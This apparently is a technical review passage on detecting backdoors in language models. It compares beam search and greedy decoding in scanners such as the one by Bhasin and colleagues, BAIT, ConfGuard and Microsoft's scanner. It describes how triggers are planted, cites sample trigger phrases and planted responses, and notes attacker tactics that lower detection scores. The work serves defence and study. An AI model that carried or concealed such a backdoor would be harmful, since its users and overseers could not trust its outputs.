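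The method is particularly efficient when there is hidden text, because it only extends partial continuations that are at least as probable as the winner. If the winner has a likelihood of 0.44, no more than two partial continuations of any given length can be that probable. The search then needs at most 31 evaluations for 16 tokens instead of 481. But most start tokens lead into ordinary text, where the winner has a very low likelihood and much of the beam is more probable. An auditor could abandon a search once its best remaining candidate falls below some minimum likelihood, but might then miss a hidden sequence with an improbable opening.

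Several other conditions limit the saving. An auditor who wants to read all B continuations has to let the search run until it has completed B of them. Length-normalised scores can rise as the text grows, so a search that uses them can stop only when no unfinished candidate could overtake the best finished one. The search may need to keep caches for B partial continuations at every length instead of only the current one, which raises the worst-case memory from O(B) to O(BL) stored states. The search also extends one candidate at a time, so the auditor has to run searches from several start tokens together to benefit from batching.

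### Storing shared text once

The partial continuations in a beam search often begin with the same tokens, and a conventional program stores a separate copy of those tokens for each continuation. Chan and colleagues store them in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch until they diverge. In their example with three continuations, this reduces the cache from 21 tokens to 12. A mask prevents tokens on one branch from attending to those on another, and their program periodically deletes the branches that the search has pruned.

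The table compares the two methods at width 9, the widest beam the conventional program could run on all three tasks. Memory figures show peak use per token of input and output, not counting the model.

| Task and average prompt | Greedy decoding | Separate caches | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, 181 tokens | 9.11 tokens/s, 1.28 MB | 6.63 tokens/s, 9.12 MB | 6.72 tokens/s, 2.42 MB |
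| News summaries, 910 tokens | 8.96 tokens/s, 1.41 MB | 5.25 tokens/s, 11.99 MB | 6.73 tokens/s, 1.51 MB |
| Meeting summaries, 4,133 tokens | 7.17 tokens/s, 1.68 MB | 2.37 tokens/s, 13.21 MB | 5.15 tokens/s, 1.56 MB |

At width 15, sharing the cache reduced memory on the news task from 19.95 to 1.55 MB per token, and the conventional program, which keeps separate caches, ran out of memory on the meeting transcripts. Both programs should in principle return the same text, and Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality. On the meeting task at width 3, however, the scores were 0.130 with separate caches and 0.149 with a shared one. Chan and colleagues attribute such gaps to implementation details and the order of parallel operations. An auditor can check a suspicious continuation by scoring it again in a single ordinary run of the model.

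Much of this saving comes from the long prompt that all beams share. *Saffron-1* (2025), which applies a simplified version of the same cache to tree search for safety, also bases its expected savings on common prefixes. A search from a single start token has no prompt to share, so sharing saves almost nothing if the beams diverge at the first token. This matters little in a 16-token search. In a 1,000-token search, if the 32 continuations shared their first 900 tokens, the cache would hold 4,100 tokens instead of 32,000 and shrink from 16.8 GB to about 2.1 GB.

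### Support in current software

Because chat services mostly use sampling, developers of inference software have put less effort into making beam search fast. For conventional beam search, Chan and colleagues used Hugging Face's Transformers library, which keeps a separate cache for each beam. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, planned to remove beam search from the engine's core and emulate it from outside. The current vLLM code still offers beam search, but submits each partial continuation as a new request. Prefix caching, which Red Hat (2025) lists among the features of the redesigned engine, can avoid some of the repeated computation.

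By default, vLLM divides each log-likelihood by the length of the text. An auditor who wants the 1/(B+1) guarantee has to set the length penalty to 0, which restores the ranking by likelihood.

Beam search in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM engine has come with restrictions. An example in NVIDIA's documentation fixes the beam width when the program loads the model and switches off two optimisations: preparing the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one, and launching many GPU operations as a single recorded sequence. In October 2025, a developer who added beam search to the engine's newer PyTorch-based component noted that NVIDIA's implementation still needed better performance. It did return token probabilities, which an auditor needs. In January, NVIDIA (2026) removed the list of prerequisites for beam search from its documentation, so some of the restrictions may no longer apply.

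The open-source engine xLLM has a dedicated beam search function, and the example in its *Offline Inference* guide sets a beam width of 2 with four candidate tokens per beam. According to the guide's Chinese edition, *离线推理*, the number of candidates equals the beam width by default, which is enough for a full beam search.

The gap between beam search and greedy decoding may be much larger for an auditor who can only reach a model through a commercial API. One request can return a whole greedy continuation with its probabilities, so Bhasin and colleagues' audit would take 2,400 requests with greedy decoding. If the provider doesn't offer beam search, the auditor has to run the search themselves and request the next-token probabilities for each partial continuation. At one partial continuation per request, the audit would take 288,600 requests, about 120 times as many, although the model would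 generate only 7.5 times as many tokens.

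## Which search did better at finding planted backdoors?

Greedy decoding did slightly better in the only known test that compares the two searches on backdoored models. Bhasin and colleagues used each search to score 12 models, half of them backdoored. Greedy decoding separated the two groups perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0. Beam search reached 0.97, because one clean model contained a harmless sequence that looked like a backdoor. The test is weak evidence that greedy decoding is better, because the gap comes from a single misranked pair of models and the two searches ran with different settings.

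### The models in the test

The models come from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built them for an April 2024 competition round. According to NIST's web page for that round, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, each model is Llama 2 7B with further training on English text. NIST retrained all the weights in half the models and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for the other half.

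Competing teams received two backdoored models to develop their detectors on. They received no clean ones, and NIST pointed them to a public repository for examples. The 12 test models stayed on NIST's server, where each submitted program had 30 minutes of computing time per model.

Every backdoor in the round is a fixed phrase that makes the model produce another fixed phrase. Bhasin and colleagues list six such pairs for the training models. For example, "Both structural features are essential for vitamin activity" produces "Enlarge to view labels", and "ampere for electric current" produces "Where Are We Going". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report on the programme by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), gives the conditions for including a backdoored model. Each of its triggers had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU,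 a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to ensure that planting the backdoors had not ruined it.

Search by decoding suits triggers that the model completes when given the first word. Reese and colleagues describe a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model always supplied the other two words. They conclude that such backdoors were very easy to detect, and later rounds used less predictable ones.

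### Choosing where to start

Bhasin and colleagues filter the start tokens, decode from those that remain, and verify whatever looks suspicious. To filter the tokens, they give the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 only the start-of-text marker and compare the probabilities the models assign to each possible next token. They keep the 600 tokens whose probability is highest in the suspect model relative to the clean one.

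Two other rankings used the size of the change in either direction and the suspect model's probabilities alone. Ranking by the increase gave a higher ROC-AUC than either. This makes sense if planting a phrase mainly makes its opening token more likely, because tokens that became less likely would then be irrelevant.

A looser filter that removes about 90% of the vocabulary kept the opening tokens of all the true triggers. The 600-token filter removes 98% and loses some of those opening tokens. One possible reason is that the filter checks only the start of a text, whereas NIST inserted the triggers at random places in the training prompts, so the opening token of some triggers may have become only slightly more likely at the start. The loss did no harm in this test because the models contained several triggers and the filter kept the strongest ones. In a model with a single trigger, the same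 loss could cause both searches to miss the backdoor. Keeping 10% of the vocabulary, or about 3,200 tokens, would avoid this but require roughly five times the computation.

### Why greedy decoding needs a context token

Bhasin and colleagues found that greedy decoding fails when a trigger opens with a very common token. Their example is the trigger "The books have been translated into 64 languages", which greedy decoding produces from "The books" but not from "The" or "books" alone. Thousands of words can follow "The", and greedy decoding takes only the most probable one. Text that starts with "books" already differs from the planted sentence.

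This problem is common, since four of the six listed triggers begin with "The", "It" or "Both". Greedy decoding therefore needs a context token in front of each start token. Bhasin and colleagues took their four contexts from the filter's output because the filter already tends to select common tokens.

The search can sometimes find a trigger even from an unsuitable context. One reported candidate is "The Ice", although the planted sentence starts with "Ice formations". A distinctive word such as "Ice" can apparently lead into the sentence even after an unrelated "The". The trigger about books, however, needs the right context, and greedy decoding would probably have missed it if "The" had not been one of the four contexts.

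Beam search identified all the true triggers starting from single tokens, without contexts. From "The", a beam of width 32 can follow "books" if it is among the 32 most probable next words and its continuations stay in the beam for the next few steps. Getting past an improbable opening in this way is the clearest advantage of beam search in the study.

### How the search flags a continuation

Bhasin and colleagues scored each 16-token continuation by its high-confidence subsequence, the longest unbroken run of tokens whose probabilities all reach a threshold τ. For token probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its length is

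max { j − i : pₖ ≥ τ for all i ≤ k < j }

where i is the position at which a run begins and j is the first position after it. They set τ to 0.9 for greedy decoding and 0.975 for beam search, and in both cases flagged runs of at least five tokens.

Suppose eight tokens have the probabilities 0.04, 0.97, 0.99, 0.93, 0.98, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.40. The sequence's likelihood is 0.013 because the first and last tokens are improbable. At τ = 0.9, the middle six tokens form an unbroken run, so the search flags the sequence. At τ = 0.975, the longest run is two tokens, so the search discards the sequence. Five tokens that each just meet the threshold have a joint probability of 0.59 at τ = 0.9 and 0.88 at τ = 0.975, so beam search had to meet a considerably stricter standard.

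The measure covers the trigger and the response together, and the run can come from either. Five of the six listed triggers have at least six words, so a model that outputs the trigger may be flagged before it reaches the response. This helps because 16 tokens are often too few for both. For example, the trigger about books and its response, "Arbroath railway station United Kingdom National rail code", total 16 words and probably more than 16 tokens. The search can therefore detect a backdoor without showing the auditor everything the backdoor does.

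The published beam search algorithm scores only one continuation per start token, although a beam of width 32 holds up to 32. If the beam ranks continuations by likelihood, the top one may not have the longest run of near-certain tokens. Scoring every continuation in the beam would take almost no extra computation and might find more triggers, but it would also flag more harmless text.

### Verifying the candidates

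Many flagged sequences are harmless. Bhasin and colleagues attribute these to the training process and use a two-part check to separate them from backdoors. First, they append an instruction that should not change the meaning, such as "Be concise" or "Reply in English", and compare the model's new output with the original output. Their similarity score combines closeness in meaning, as judged by a small language model, with the proportion of words the two outputs share. If the added instruction changes the output a lot, they treat the candidate as a trigger. They reason that an ordinary prompt should still get much the same answer, while a trigger may stop working when more text follows it.

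They tested this first check on every trigger in their backdoored models and on five clean prompts they wrote, and it made no mistakes. However, five ordinary prompts are an easy comparison. The difficult cases are harmless sequences that the model recites with near certainty, and the test didn't include any.

The second check uses small changes to the characters. It changes the candidate to lower case, upper case or title case, or inserts one of seven special characters, so that "The Ice" becomes "The!Ice". A true trigger should still produce the same response, while a harmless sequence should lead to different text. Bhasin and colleagues measure this with the activation fraction:

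activation fraction = number of times the most frequent response appears / (P × C)

Here P is the number of alterations and C is the number of contexts. With 10 alterations in each of 5 contexts, a candidate whose most frequent response appears in 40 of the 50 runs has an activation fraction of 0.8. The model's suspicion score, called its Trojan probability, is the highest activation fraction of any candidate.

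Because the score is a maximum, additional candidates can raise it but never lower it, and one persistent harmless sequence can make a clean model look backdoored. A more thorough search is more likely to find such a sequence. Beam search can therefore find more high-likelihood text than greedy decoding and still rank the models less accurately.

Bhasin and colleagues recommend beam search only for finding candidates. Verification depends on the model no longer producing a harmless sequence when the input changes, but a wide search might still recover the same text.

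### A test on a different kind of backdoor

A separate test of the verification method used neither search. It used five Llama 2 models that had been poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. A secret string makes these models give harmful answers in general, not one fixed response. Those answers aren't unusually likely, so the high-confidence subsequence is no use here.

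The models come from a contest in which teams searched for strings that produced the most harmful answers. A reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful text. For one model, *Competition Report* (2024) lists a score of −5.184 for the planted trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" and −7.089 for a garbled string from one team. The strength of the effect is therefore not enough to identify which string someone planted.

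Bhasin and colleagues tried to tell planted triggers from the contestants' other strings by measuring how much the reward changed when they altered each string. In the first model, appending instructions changed the average reward by 7% for the planted trigger and by an average of 136% for the contestants' strings. In the fourth, the figures were 73% and 141%. Across the five models, this method gave a ROC-AUC of 0.90 with appended instructions and 0.84 with character changes. Some contestants had found the trigger itself or a near copy, such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal" without its final exclamation mark. Altering a near copy should change the reward about as much as altering the original, so counting it as a wrong answer would make the method look worse than it is.

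### Do true triggers survive large changes?

Bhasin and colleagues are inconsistent about how true triggers respond to an appended instruction. In the overview of their method, they write that true triggers persist and other strings don't. In the detailed description, the true triggers are the ones that break, and the decision rule depends on this. In the RLHF test, the planted triggers are again the more robust ones. An auditor who followed the overview would discard the candidates that the detailed procedure keeps.

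Differences between backdoors might explain part of this. Reese and colleagues report that NIST trained some models with the response immediately after the trigger and others with it anywhere later in the text. Extra words after the trigger could suppress the response in the first kind but not necessarily in the second. In the RLHF models, the trigger changes the model's general behaviour, so an appended "Be concise" has no fixed response to interrupt. If this explanation is right, no single rule fits every backdoor, and an auditor should first check the direction of the effect on a model with a known backdoor of the suspected type. The character-level check doesn't have this problem, because Bhasin and colleagues expect true triggers to survive small changes throughout.

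### What the two searches found

Greedy decoding and beam search both found all the true triggers in the training models. Their scores differed in how well they separated backdoored models from clean ones.

With greedy decoding, no clean model scored above 15%, and the backdoored models scored higher, though their scores varied widely. With beam search, the backdoored models scored consistently high, but the clean models' scores varied a lot, and one clean model contained the harmless sequence that survived verification. An auditor with only one suspect model could therefore interpret a score of 60% more easily under greedy decoding, where it would be well outside the clean range.

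The candidate counts also seem to differ greatly. The table gives these counts for five backdoored models before and after verification.

| Model | Greedy, before | Greedy, after | Beam, before | Beam, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 11 | 51 | 47 |
| 2 | 112 | 67 | 100 | 92 |
| 3 | 93 | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| 4 | 174 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| 5 | 91 | 28 | 64 | 57 |
| Total | 539 | 157 | 264 | 235 |

Greedy decoding flagged about twice as many candidates as beam search, but it also had four times as many starting points. Across the five models, it ran 12,000 searches (2,400 per model), while beam search ran 3,000 (600 per model). Beam search flagged 8.8% of its searches and greedy decoding 4.5%, so beam search was about twice as likely per starting point to reach a near-certain run, even though it used the stricter threshold.

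Verification removed 71% of the greedy candidates but 11% of the beam search candidates. This difference doesn't show that beam search found better candidates, or false ones that were harder to remove, because the beam search figures include only the first check. In that variant, Bhasin and colleagues used the character changes later, to generate text for a clustering step. The counts also don't show how many different backdoors each search found, since several starting points can lead to the same planted sentence.

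### How much the difference of 0.03 means

The reported 0.97 means that one of the 36 pairs of models was in the wrong order, since two would give 0.94. The harmless sequence therefore raised its model above only one of the six backdoored models. With a suitable cut-off, beam search could have caught five of the six with no false alarms, or all six with one.

Both results are much better than chance. There are 924 ways to assign six of the 12 ranks to the backdoored models, and only two give a ROC-AUC of 0.97 or more. Random ranking would do this well about once in 460 attempts.

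However, the test had too few clean models to show which search is better. If greedy decoding gave a misleadingly high score to one clean model in ten, it would still make no such error on six clean models more than half the time. With a different set of clean models, greedy decoding could easily have produced a false positive and beam search none.

It is also unclear whether both searches were tested on the same 12 models. Bhasin and colleagues label the beam search result "Rev2", but they label one of their greedy experiments, on the training models, "Rev1". Reese and colleagues confirm that the round had two revisions. Both sets of results are consistent with six models of each kind, but these could be different models.

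Other details are hard to reconcile. Bhasin and colleagues report candidate counts for seven backdoored models, although the test set has six and the training set two. Models 6 and 7 have the same triggers and counts as models 1 and 2, so the table above leaves them out. The paper also states that neither search found any candidates in clean models. If that were true of the clean test models, there would have been no candidates to verify and the false positive could not have occurred, so the statement presumably refers to other models or settings.

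### Three differences besides the search

The first difference is the threshold τ, which was 0.975 for beam search and 0.9 for greedy decoding. The higher threshold probably removed some harmless candidates, so beam search might have produced more false positives at 0.9. The higher threshold might also have removed some weaker triggers.

The second is the use of context tokens, which gave greedy decoding four attempts from each start token. Bhasin and colleagues included these tokens when they adapted greedy decoding to the task, but beam search did not use them. Nobody has reported how beam search performs with the same contexts.

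The third is clustering, which may matter most for the false positive. With greedy decoding, only identical responses count towards the activation fraction. For beam search, Bhasin and colleagues used DBSCAN, which groups similar items and labels isolated ones as noise. They introduced it because exact matching treated "produced in the liver" and "produced by the liver" as different responses. If the first appeared in 20 of 50 runs and the second in 15, exact matching would give an activation fraction of 0.4 and clustering would give 0.7.

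Clustering can raise the scores of clean models in the same way. Bhasin and colleagues attribute the higher scores under beam search to its ability to find sequences that are more robust to changes, but counting more generously would also raise scores. Without results for greedy decoding with clustering, or for beam search without it, nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the search.

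Bhasin and colleagues report the best-performing set-ups and chose the filter that gave the best ROC-AUC. NIST's training set contains no clean models, so they needed other models to calculate that figure. If they used the test models, both results are probably too optimistic. Reese and colleagues found that detectors throughout the programme easily overfitted to the data of a particular round.

### Would beam search do better on other models?

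Bhasin and colleagues expect that greedy decoding may become less accurate when attackers conceal backdoors more effectively, and that beam search should generalise better to other datasets, but they ran the two searches only on the TrojAI models. The example of "The books" supports their expectation, because an auditor can't count on having the right context token for an unknown trigger. The false positive is a reason for doubt, since a larger collection of clean models would contain more harmless sequences of the same kind. They also warn that their clustering may work poorly when a trigger has to be complete before it has any effect.

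The April 2024 round was too easy to show which search was better, because good and mediocre methods could get the same score. Four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the original test set, according to Reese and colleagues, and the winning scanner, BAIT, did so on both revisions.

Reese and colleagues also ran the best detectors from those four teams on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the round. The triggers in these models all fell short of the 95% success rate. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Models like these would test the two searches better, because weaker backdoors should make the planted tokens less certain, and greedy decoding is then more likely to leave the planted text. Weaker backdoors could also break up the long runs that both variants look for. In the next language-model round, where a fixed trigger changed the content of an answer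 instead of producing a fixed phrase, the submitted detectors scored below 0.6.

No independent replication of the comparison appears to have been published, but one is now possible. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* records the public release of the 12 test models in August 2025, seven months after the paper appeared. A replication could run both searches on the same models at both thresholds, with and without clustering. It should also include many more clean models, because six are too few to measure how often either search raises a false alarm. Clean models are easy to make by training copies of Llama 2 7B on ordinary text.

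## How do other backdoor scanners choose how many paths to follow?

Few other scanners rely on a standard beam search. BAIT, the scanner that won the April 2024 TrojAI round, follows one path at a time and checks alternatives only where the next token is uncertain. Microsoft's scanner collects 510 outputs from a single starting point, nearly all of them by sampling. Two entrants in a backdoor puzzle did use beam search, but they ranked continuations by comparing the suspect model with its base model. A scanner needs very few paths to find a response with fixed wording once it has the first token or two. If the response varies, the scanner needs several outputs and a way to compare them.

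### Searching for the response instead of the trigger

Bhasin and colleagues start from the opening of a trigger and let the model continue towards the response. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) skip the trigger and take 20 harmless prompts, such as a request for a simple meal for children. They append the same token to each prompt as the start of the model's answer. Normally the answers diverge, because each follows its own prompt. But if the token begins a planted response, a backdoored model tends to continue with the planted words after every prompt, even though none contains the trigger.

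The scanner builds one continuation from each token in the vocabulary. At each step, it averages the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, chooses one token and appends it to every prompt. A continuation's Q-score is the mean of its tokens' averaged probabilities, and the scanner classifies a model as backdoored if any continuation scores above 0.9.

The Q-score averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, so one improbable token lowers it only slightly. A sequence with nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.17 has a likelihood of 0.16 but a Q-score of 0.91, so the scanner would still flag it.

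### Why the rest of the response follows from its first token

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on how strongly a backdoored model predicts each token of the planted response. They assume that the trigger and the response occur only in the poisoned training examples. They also assume that, by the end of training, the model predicts every token of a response equally well on average. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the t-th token of the planted response, given the earlier ones and an arbitrary training prompt. Then, approximately,

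Q(t) ≥ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)(1−β^(1/m))/(V−1)]  for t = 2, …, m

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples, m is the length of the response and V is the vocabulary size. α is the average likelihood of the planted response when the trigger is present, and β is the average likelihood of the correct response to a clean prompt.

The bound comes from Bayes' rule. The denominator has one term for each way an answer can begin with the planted response's first token. Either the example is poisoned, or a clean answer happens to begin with the same token. Shen and colleagues give the values ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10 for a poisoned Llama 3 8B. With its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the first term is about 0.01 and the second about 0.000001. The poisoning rate then almost cancels out, and the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m), which falls from 0.94 at the second token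 to 0.78 at the tenth. Since the bound stays above one half, the planted token is always the top choice, and greedy decoding should recover the whole response.

One step of the published proof treats a ratio as at most 1, but it can be as large as 1/ε. The bound still holds because it also follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the ratio is A/D and A is at most 1, then E[A/D] ≥ E[A]²/E[AD] ≥ E[A]²/E[D], where E is the average.

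A more serious weakness is that the derivation assumes all wrong first tokens are about equally likely in clean answers. This is reasonable for a rare word but not for "We" or "The". If 1% of clean answers began with the same token as the planted response, the bound at the second token would drop from 0.94 to 0.46, and greedy decoding would lose its guarantee. Bhasin and colleagues had the same problem with triggers that begin with common words.

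The derivation also treats the trigger's presence as random, although the model's output depends on the prompt. A model could in principle learn to produce the planted words only when the trigger is present. Ordinary poisoning doesn't train it to do so, because the training data contain no clean prompts followed by the opening of the planted response. Measurements on four poisoned models support the theory. The observed probabilities matched the bound closely when the backdoor was strong and stayed above 0.7 in the model with the weakest backdoor.

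Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who supplies the missing counterexamples by scattering pieces of the planted response through clean answers. With 10% poisoned examples and 10% counterexamples, the Q-score was still 0.93. With 20% of each, it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, while the backdoor worked 91% of the time. But the model's score on clean prompts fell by a third, and it gave the planted response to 10% of prompts without the trigger. A lower threshold would have caught this backdoor, since a clean model's Q-score was only 0.35, but it would have risked more false alarms on other models.

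### When BAIT looks at more than one token

In practice, an auditor has only a few prompts, so the averages over them are imprecise. One model that Shen and colleagues tested had the planted response "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Greedy decoding chose "are" and produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68, which would have made it the top choice. Across different sets of 20 prompts, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

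BAIT therefore measures the uncertainty at each step by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1 and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The scanner then does one of three things:

- If H is at most 0.5, it appends the most probable token.
- If H is between 0.5 and 1.0, it tries each of the five most probable tokens, runs the model one step further, and keeps the one whose best successor has the highest probability.
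- If H is 1.0 or more, it abandons the start token.

The search ends at the end-of-sequence token or after 20 tokens. In the example, H was 0.65, so the scanner looked ahead. The most likely token after "are" was "looking", with probability 0.17, and the most likely token after "have" was "kidnapped", with probability 0.99. The scanner kept "have", and from there the planted tokens were always the most likely.

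This is a one-step lookahead rather than a beam search because the scanner keeps only one path after each decision. It ranks each candidate only by the probability of its successor, not by its own. A beam of width 2 would have made the same choice here, since "have kidnapped" scores 0.17 × 0.99 = 0.17 and "are looking" scores 0.26 × 0.17 = 0.04. A beam would do better if the near-certain text began two or three tokens later.

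Shen and colleagues compared the three-way rule with two simpler rules on groups of 10 models, half of them backdoored. The training data came from Alpaca and Self-Instruct, two sets of instructions and answers.

| Tokens examined per step | Alpaca: ROC-AUC, time | Self-Instruct: ROC-AUC, time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 0.70, 1,949 s | 0.80, 1,252 s |
| 5 at every step | 1.00, 3,076 s | 1.00, 3,442 s |
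| 5 only when uncertain | 1.00, 538 s | 1.00, 693 s |

The three-way rule was faster than greedy decoding because it dropped most start tokens early. With 20 prompts, one step for all 32,000 of Llama 2's tokens takes 640,000 model evaluations, while following every start token for the full 20 tokens takes about 12 million.

Greedy decoding did much worse here than in the test by Bhasin and colleagues, where it separated the models perfectly. One likely reason is that their four context tokens gave it four separate attempts per start token. BAIT averages its 20 prompts into a single attempt, so one wrong choice loses the response. Looking at several tokens helped, but whether a full beam would help more is unknown because Shen and colleagues did not test one. They have released 91 of their backdoored and clean models, so anyone could now run that test.

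### How well BAIT detects backdoors

BAIT's full evaluation covers 153 models. On 122 open models, including the 12 from TrojAI, Shen and colleagues report a mean ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with an average of 0.61 for five methods that try to reconstruct the trigger and the response together. BAIT also perfectly separated backdoored from clean models in a set of 20 larger models, though each architecture had only three backdoored and two clean ones. It scored four models with more advanced backdoors between 0.91 and 0.94, and their clean counterparts between 0.23 and 0.57.

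The last three were OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but the Q-scores were still above 0.99. BAIT recovered two of the three responses exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", so a high score doesn't guarantee the right wording.

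Bullwinkel and colleagues had less success with BAIT on their own backdoored models. It often returned strings with a higher Q-score than the planted response, so they needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. They report that BAIT's detection rates were 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for their own scanner. The two sets of rates may not cover exactly the same models, because BAIT's rates fit totals of 13, 13 and 7 models, while the paper lists 12, 12 and 6.

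### Planted responses have no branch points

Once the search has entered a planted response, following one path is usually enough, because there are almost no other likely continuations. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "sequence lock". The paper uses "branch points" for the places in ordinary text where several continuations are plausible, and a backdoored model produces its planted response without reaching one.

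They attribute this to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a 10,000-example dataset and trains a model on it three times, the model sees the planted response 3,000 times and each clean example three times.

ConfGuard detects backdoors while a model is in use by raising an alarm when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. Such a run has a joint probability of at least 0.90. Across three models and three datasets, ConfGuard caught between 94% and almost 100% of planted responses on average. Raising the beam width adds little within such a run, since every alternative to the top token has a probability below 1%.

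However, Wang and colleagues measured these probabilities with the trigger in the prompt. Without the trigger, the lock may take a few tokens to appear, as when "have" has a probability of 0.68 and "kidnapped" has 0.99. Following extra paths is most useful during those first few tokens.

Long runs of near-certain tokens also occur in harmless answers. ConfGuard's average false alarm rate ranged from 1.4% to 18.6% and was highest for a Qwen model on a dataset of common-sense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect this model had already trained on those questions or similar ones. False alarms add up faster for an auditor, who checks hundreds of continuations per model, than for a monitor that checks one answer at a time. At a rate of 5%, decoding from 600 start tokens would produce about 30 false alarms.

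### Microsoft's 510 outputs from one starting point

Bullwinkel and colleagues search for the trigger from only one starting point per model. Chat models receive their input in a template, with special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the template up to that point and has it generate the user's message. In the main experiments, the trigger came first in every poisoned prompt, so it directly followed these tokens during training.

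From this starting point, the scanner collects one output for each of 510 decoding settings.

| Decoding method | Settings varied | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | none | 1 |
| Beam search | widths 2, 4 and 8, with three length penalties | 9 |
| Top-p sampling | size of the token pool, temperature, random seed | 250 |
| Top-k sampling | size of the token pool, temperature, random seed | 200 |
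| Plain sampling | temperature, random seed | 50 |

Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

Sampling must have produced most of the trigger appearances that Bullwinkel and colleagues report, although they don't break their results down by decoding method. Greedy decoding and beam search together supplied only 2% of the outputs, and the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of all outputs, depending on the model and the type of backdoor. At a rate of 54%, the average for Phi-4-mini with a fixed response, ten independent samples would all miss the trigger less than once in 2,000 attempts.

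Sampling also suits the next step, in which the scanner looks for strings that recur across outputs. The poisoned examples share a trigger but have different prompts after it. A single greedy output might contain one whole example, but it wouldn't show where the trigger ends. With many varied outputs, the scanner can identify the trigger as the part that stays the same. It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and joins overlapping fragments that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs.

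The scanner then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers. A candidate ranks high if it makes the output more predictable, moves it away from the model's usual answer, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of ordinary questions. If one of them makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

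The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, it ranked part of the response above the trigger. In the other two, the recurring strings it selected did not include the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute all five misses to these selection and ranking steps, which come after decoding, so more decoding paths would probably not have helped much.

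The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger perfectly either. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a search that stops matching the planted text after a few tokens can still return something useful.

### When a trigger can appear as a continuation

A model completes a trigger by itself only if training made the trigger's tokens likely. This depends on which tokens count towards the training loss. When developers train a model on pairs of prompts and responses, they can compute the loss on both or on the response alone. If they compute it on the response alone, the model still reads the trigger and learns what should follow it, but it isn't trained to predict the trigger itself. Neither greedy decoding nor a wide beam is then likely to find the trigger.

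The loss formulas in *BAIT* and *ConfGuard* count only the response. BAIT still works because it searches for the response, which is always included in the loss. The TrojAI models, by contrast, completed their triggers from the first word. So did the models of Bullwinkel and colleagues, which suggests that their loss included the prompt, though the paper doesn't state this. None of these studies trained the same backdoor with and without the prompt in the loss, so it is unknown how much of a trigger leaks when the prompt is left out.

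The reverse can also happen. In the Llama 3.1 8B models with a fixed response, the trigger appeared in 68% of the outputs but the response in only 0.5%. Someone looking only for a suspicious response would have found it in about two in 510 outputs. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore has reason to search for both the trigger and the response.

### Comparing the suspect model with its base model

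The trading firm Jane Street challenged contestants to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a 2026 write-up by one of the contestants, describes a beam search that ranks continuations by how far the suspect model departs from the original.

At each step, the program asks both models for their most probable next tokens. In the simplest version, each token's score is the difference between its two log probabilities. The program adds these up along the continuation and keeps the highest totals. The sum for a continuation w₁ … wₙ is

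log P(w₁ … wₙ) in the suspect model − log P(w₁ … wₙ) in the base model

which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. Text that both models find equally probable scores zero, however probable it is. Famous quotations and stock phrases therefore drop out of the ranking, unless the additional training changed them too.

This ranking also helps find planted texts that begin with an improbable token. Suppose the first token of a planted text has probability 0.01 in the suspect model and 0.0001 in the base model. An ordinary beam search would rank it far below a token with probability 0.5. This ranking gives it a score of log 100, or about 4.6, while a token with probability 0.5 in both models scores zero. Bhasin and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to choose start tokens, but only once per search.

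This ranking can give high scores to tokens that the suspect model would almost never produce. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion in the base model to one in a million in the suspect model scores 6.9. The contestants also tried a weighted score, and weighting by the suspect model's own probability would keep such tokens from ranking high. The 1/(B+1) guarantee no longer applies, because a ratio can rise as the text grows. Each step also requires running two models, and the auditor needs access to the right base model.

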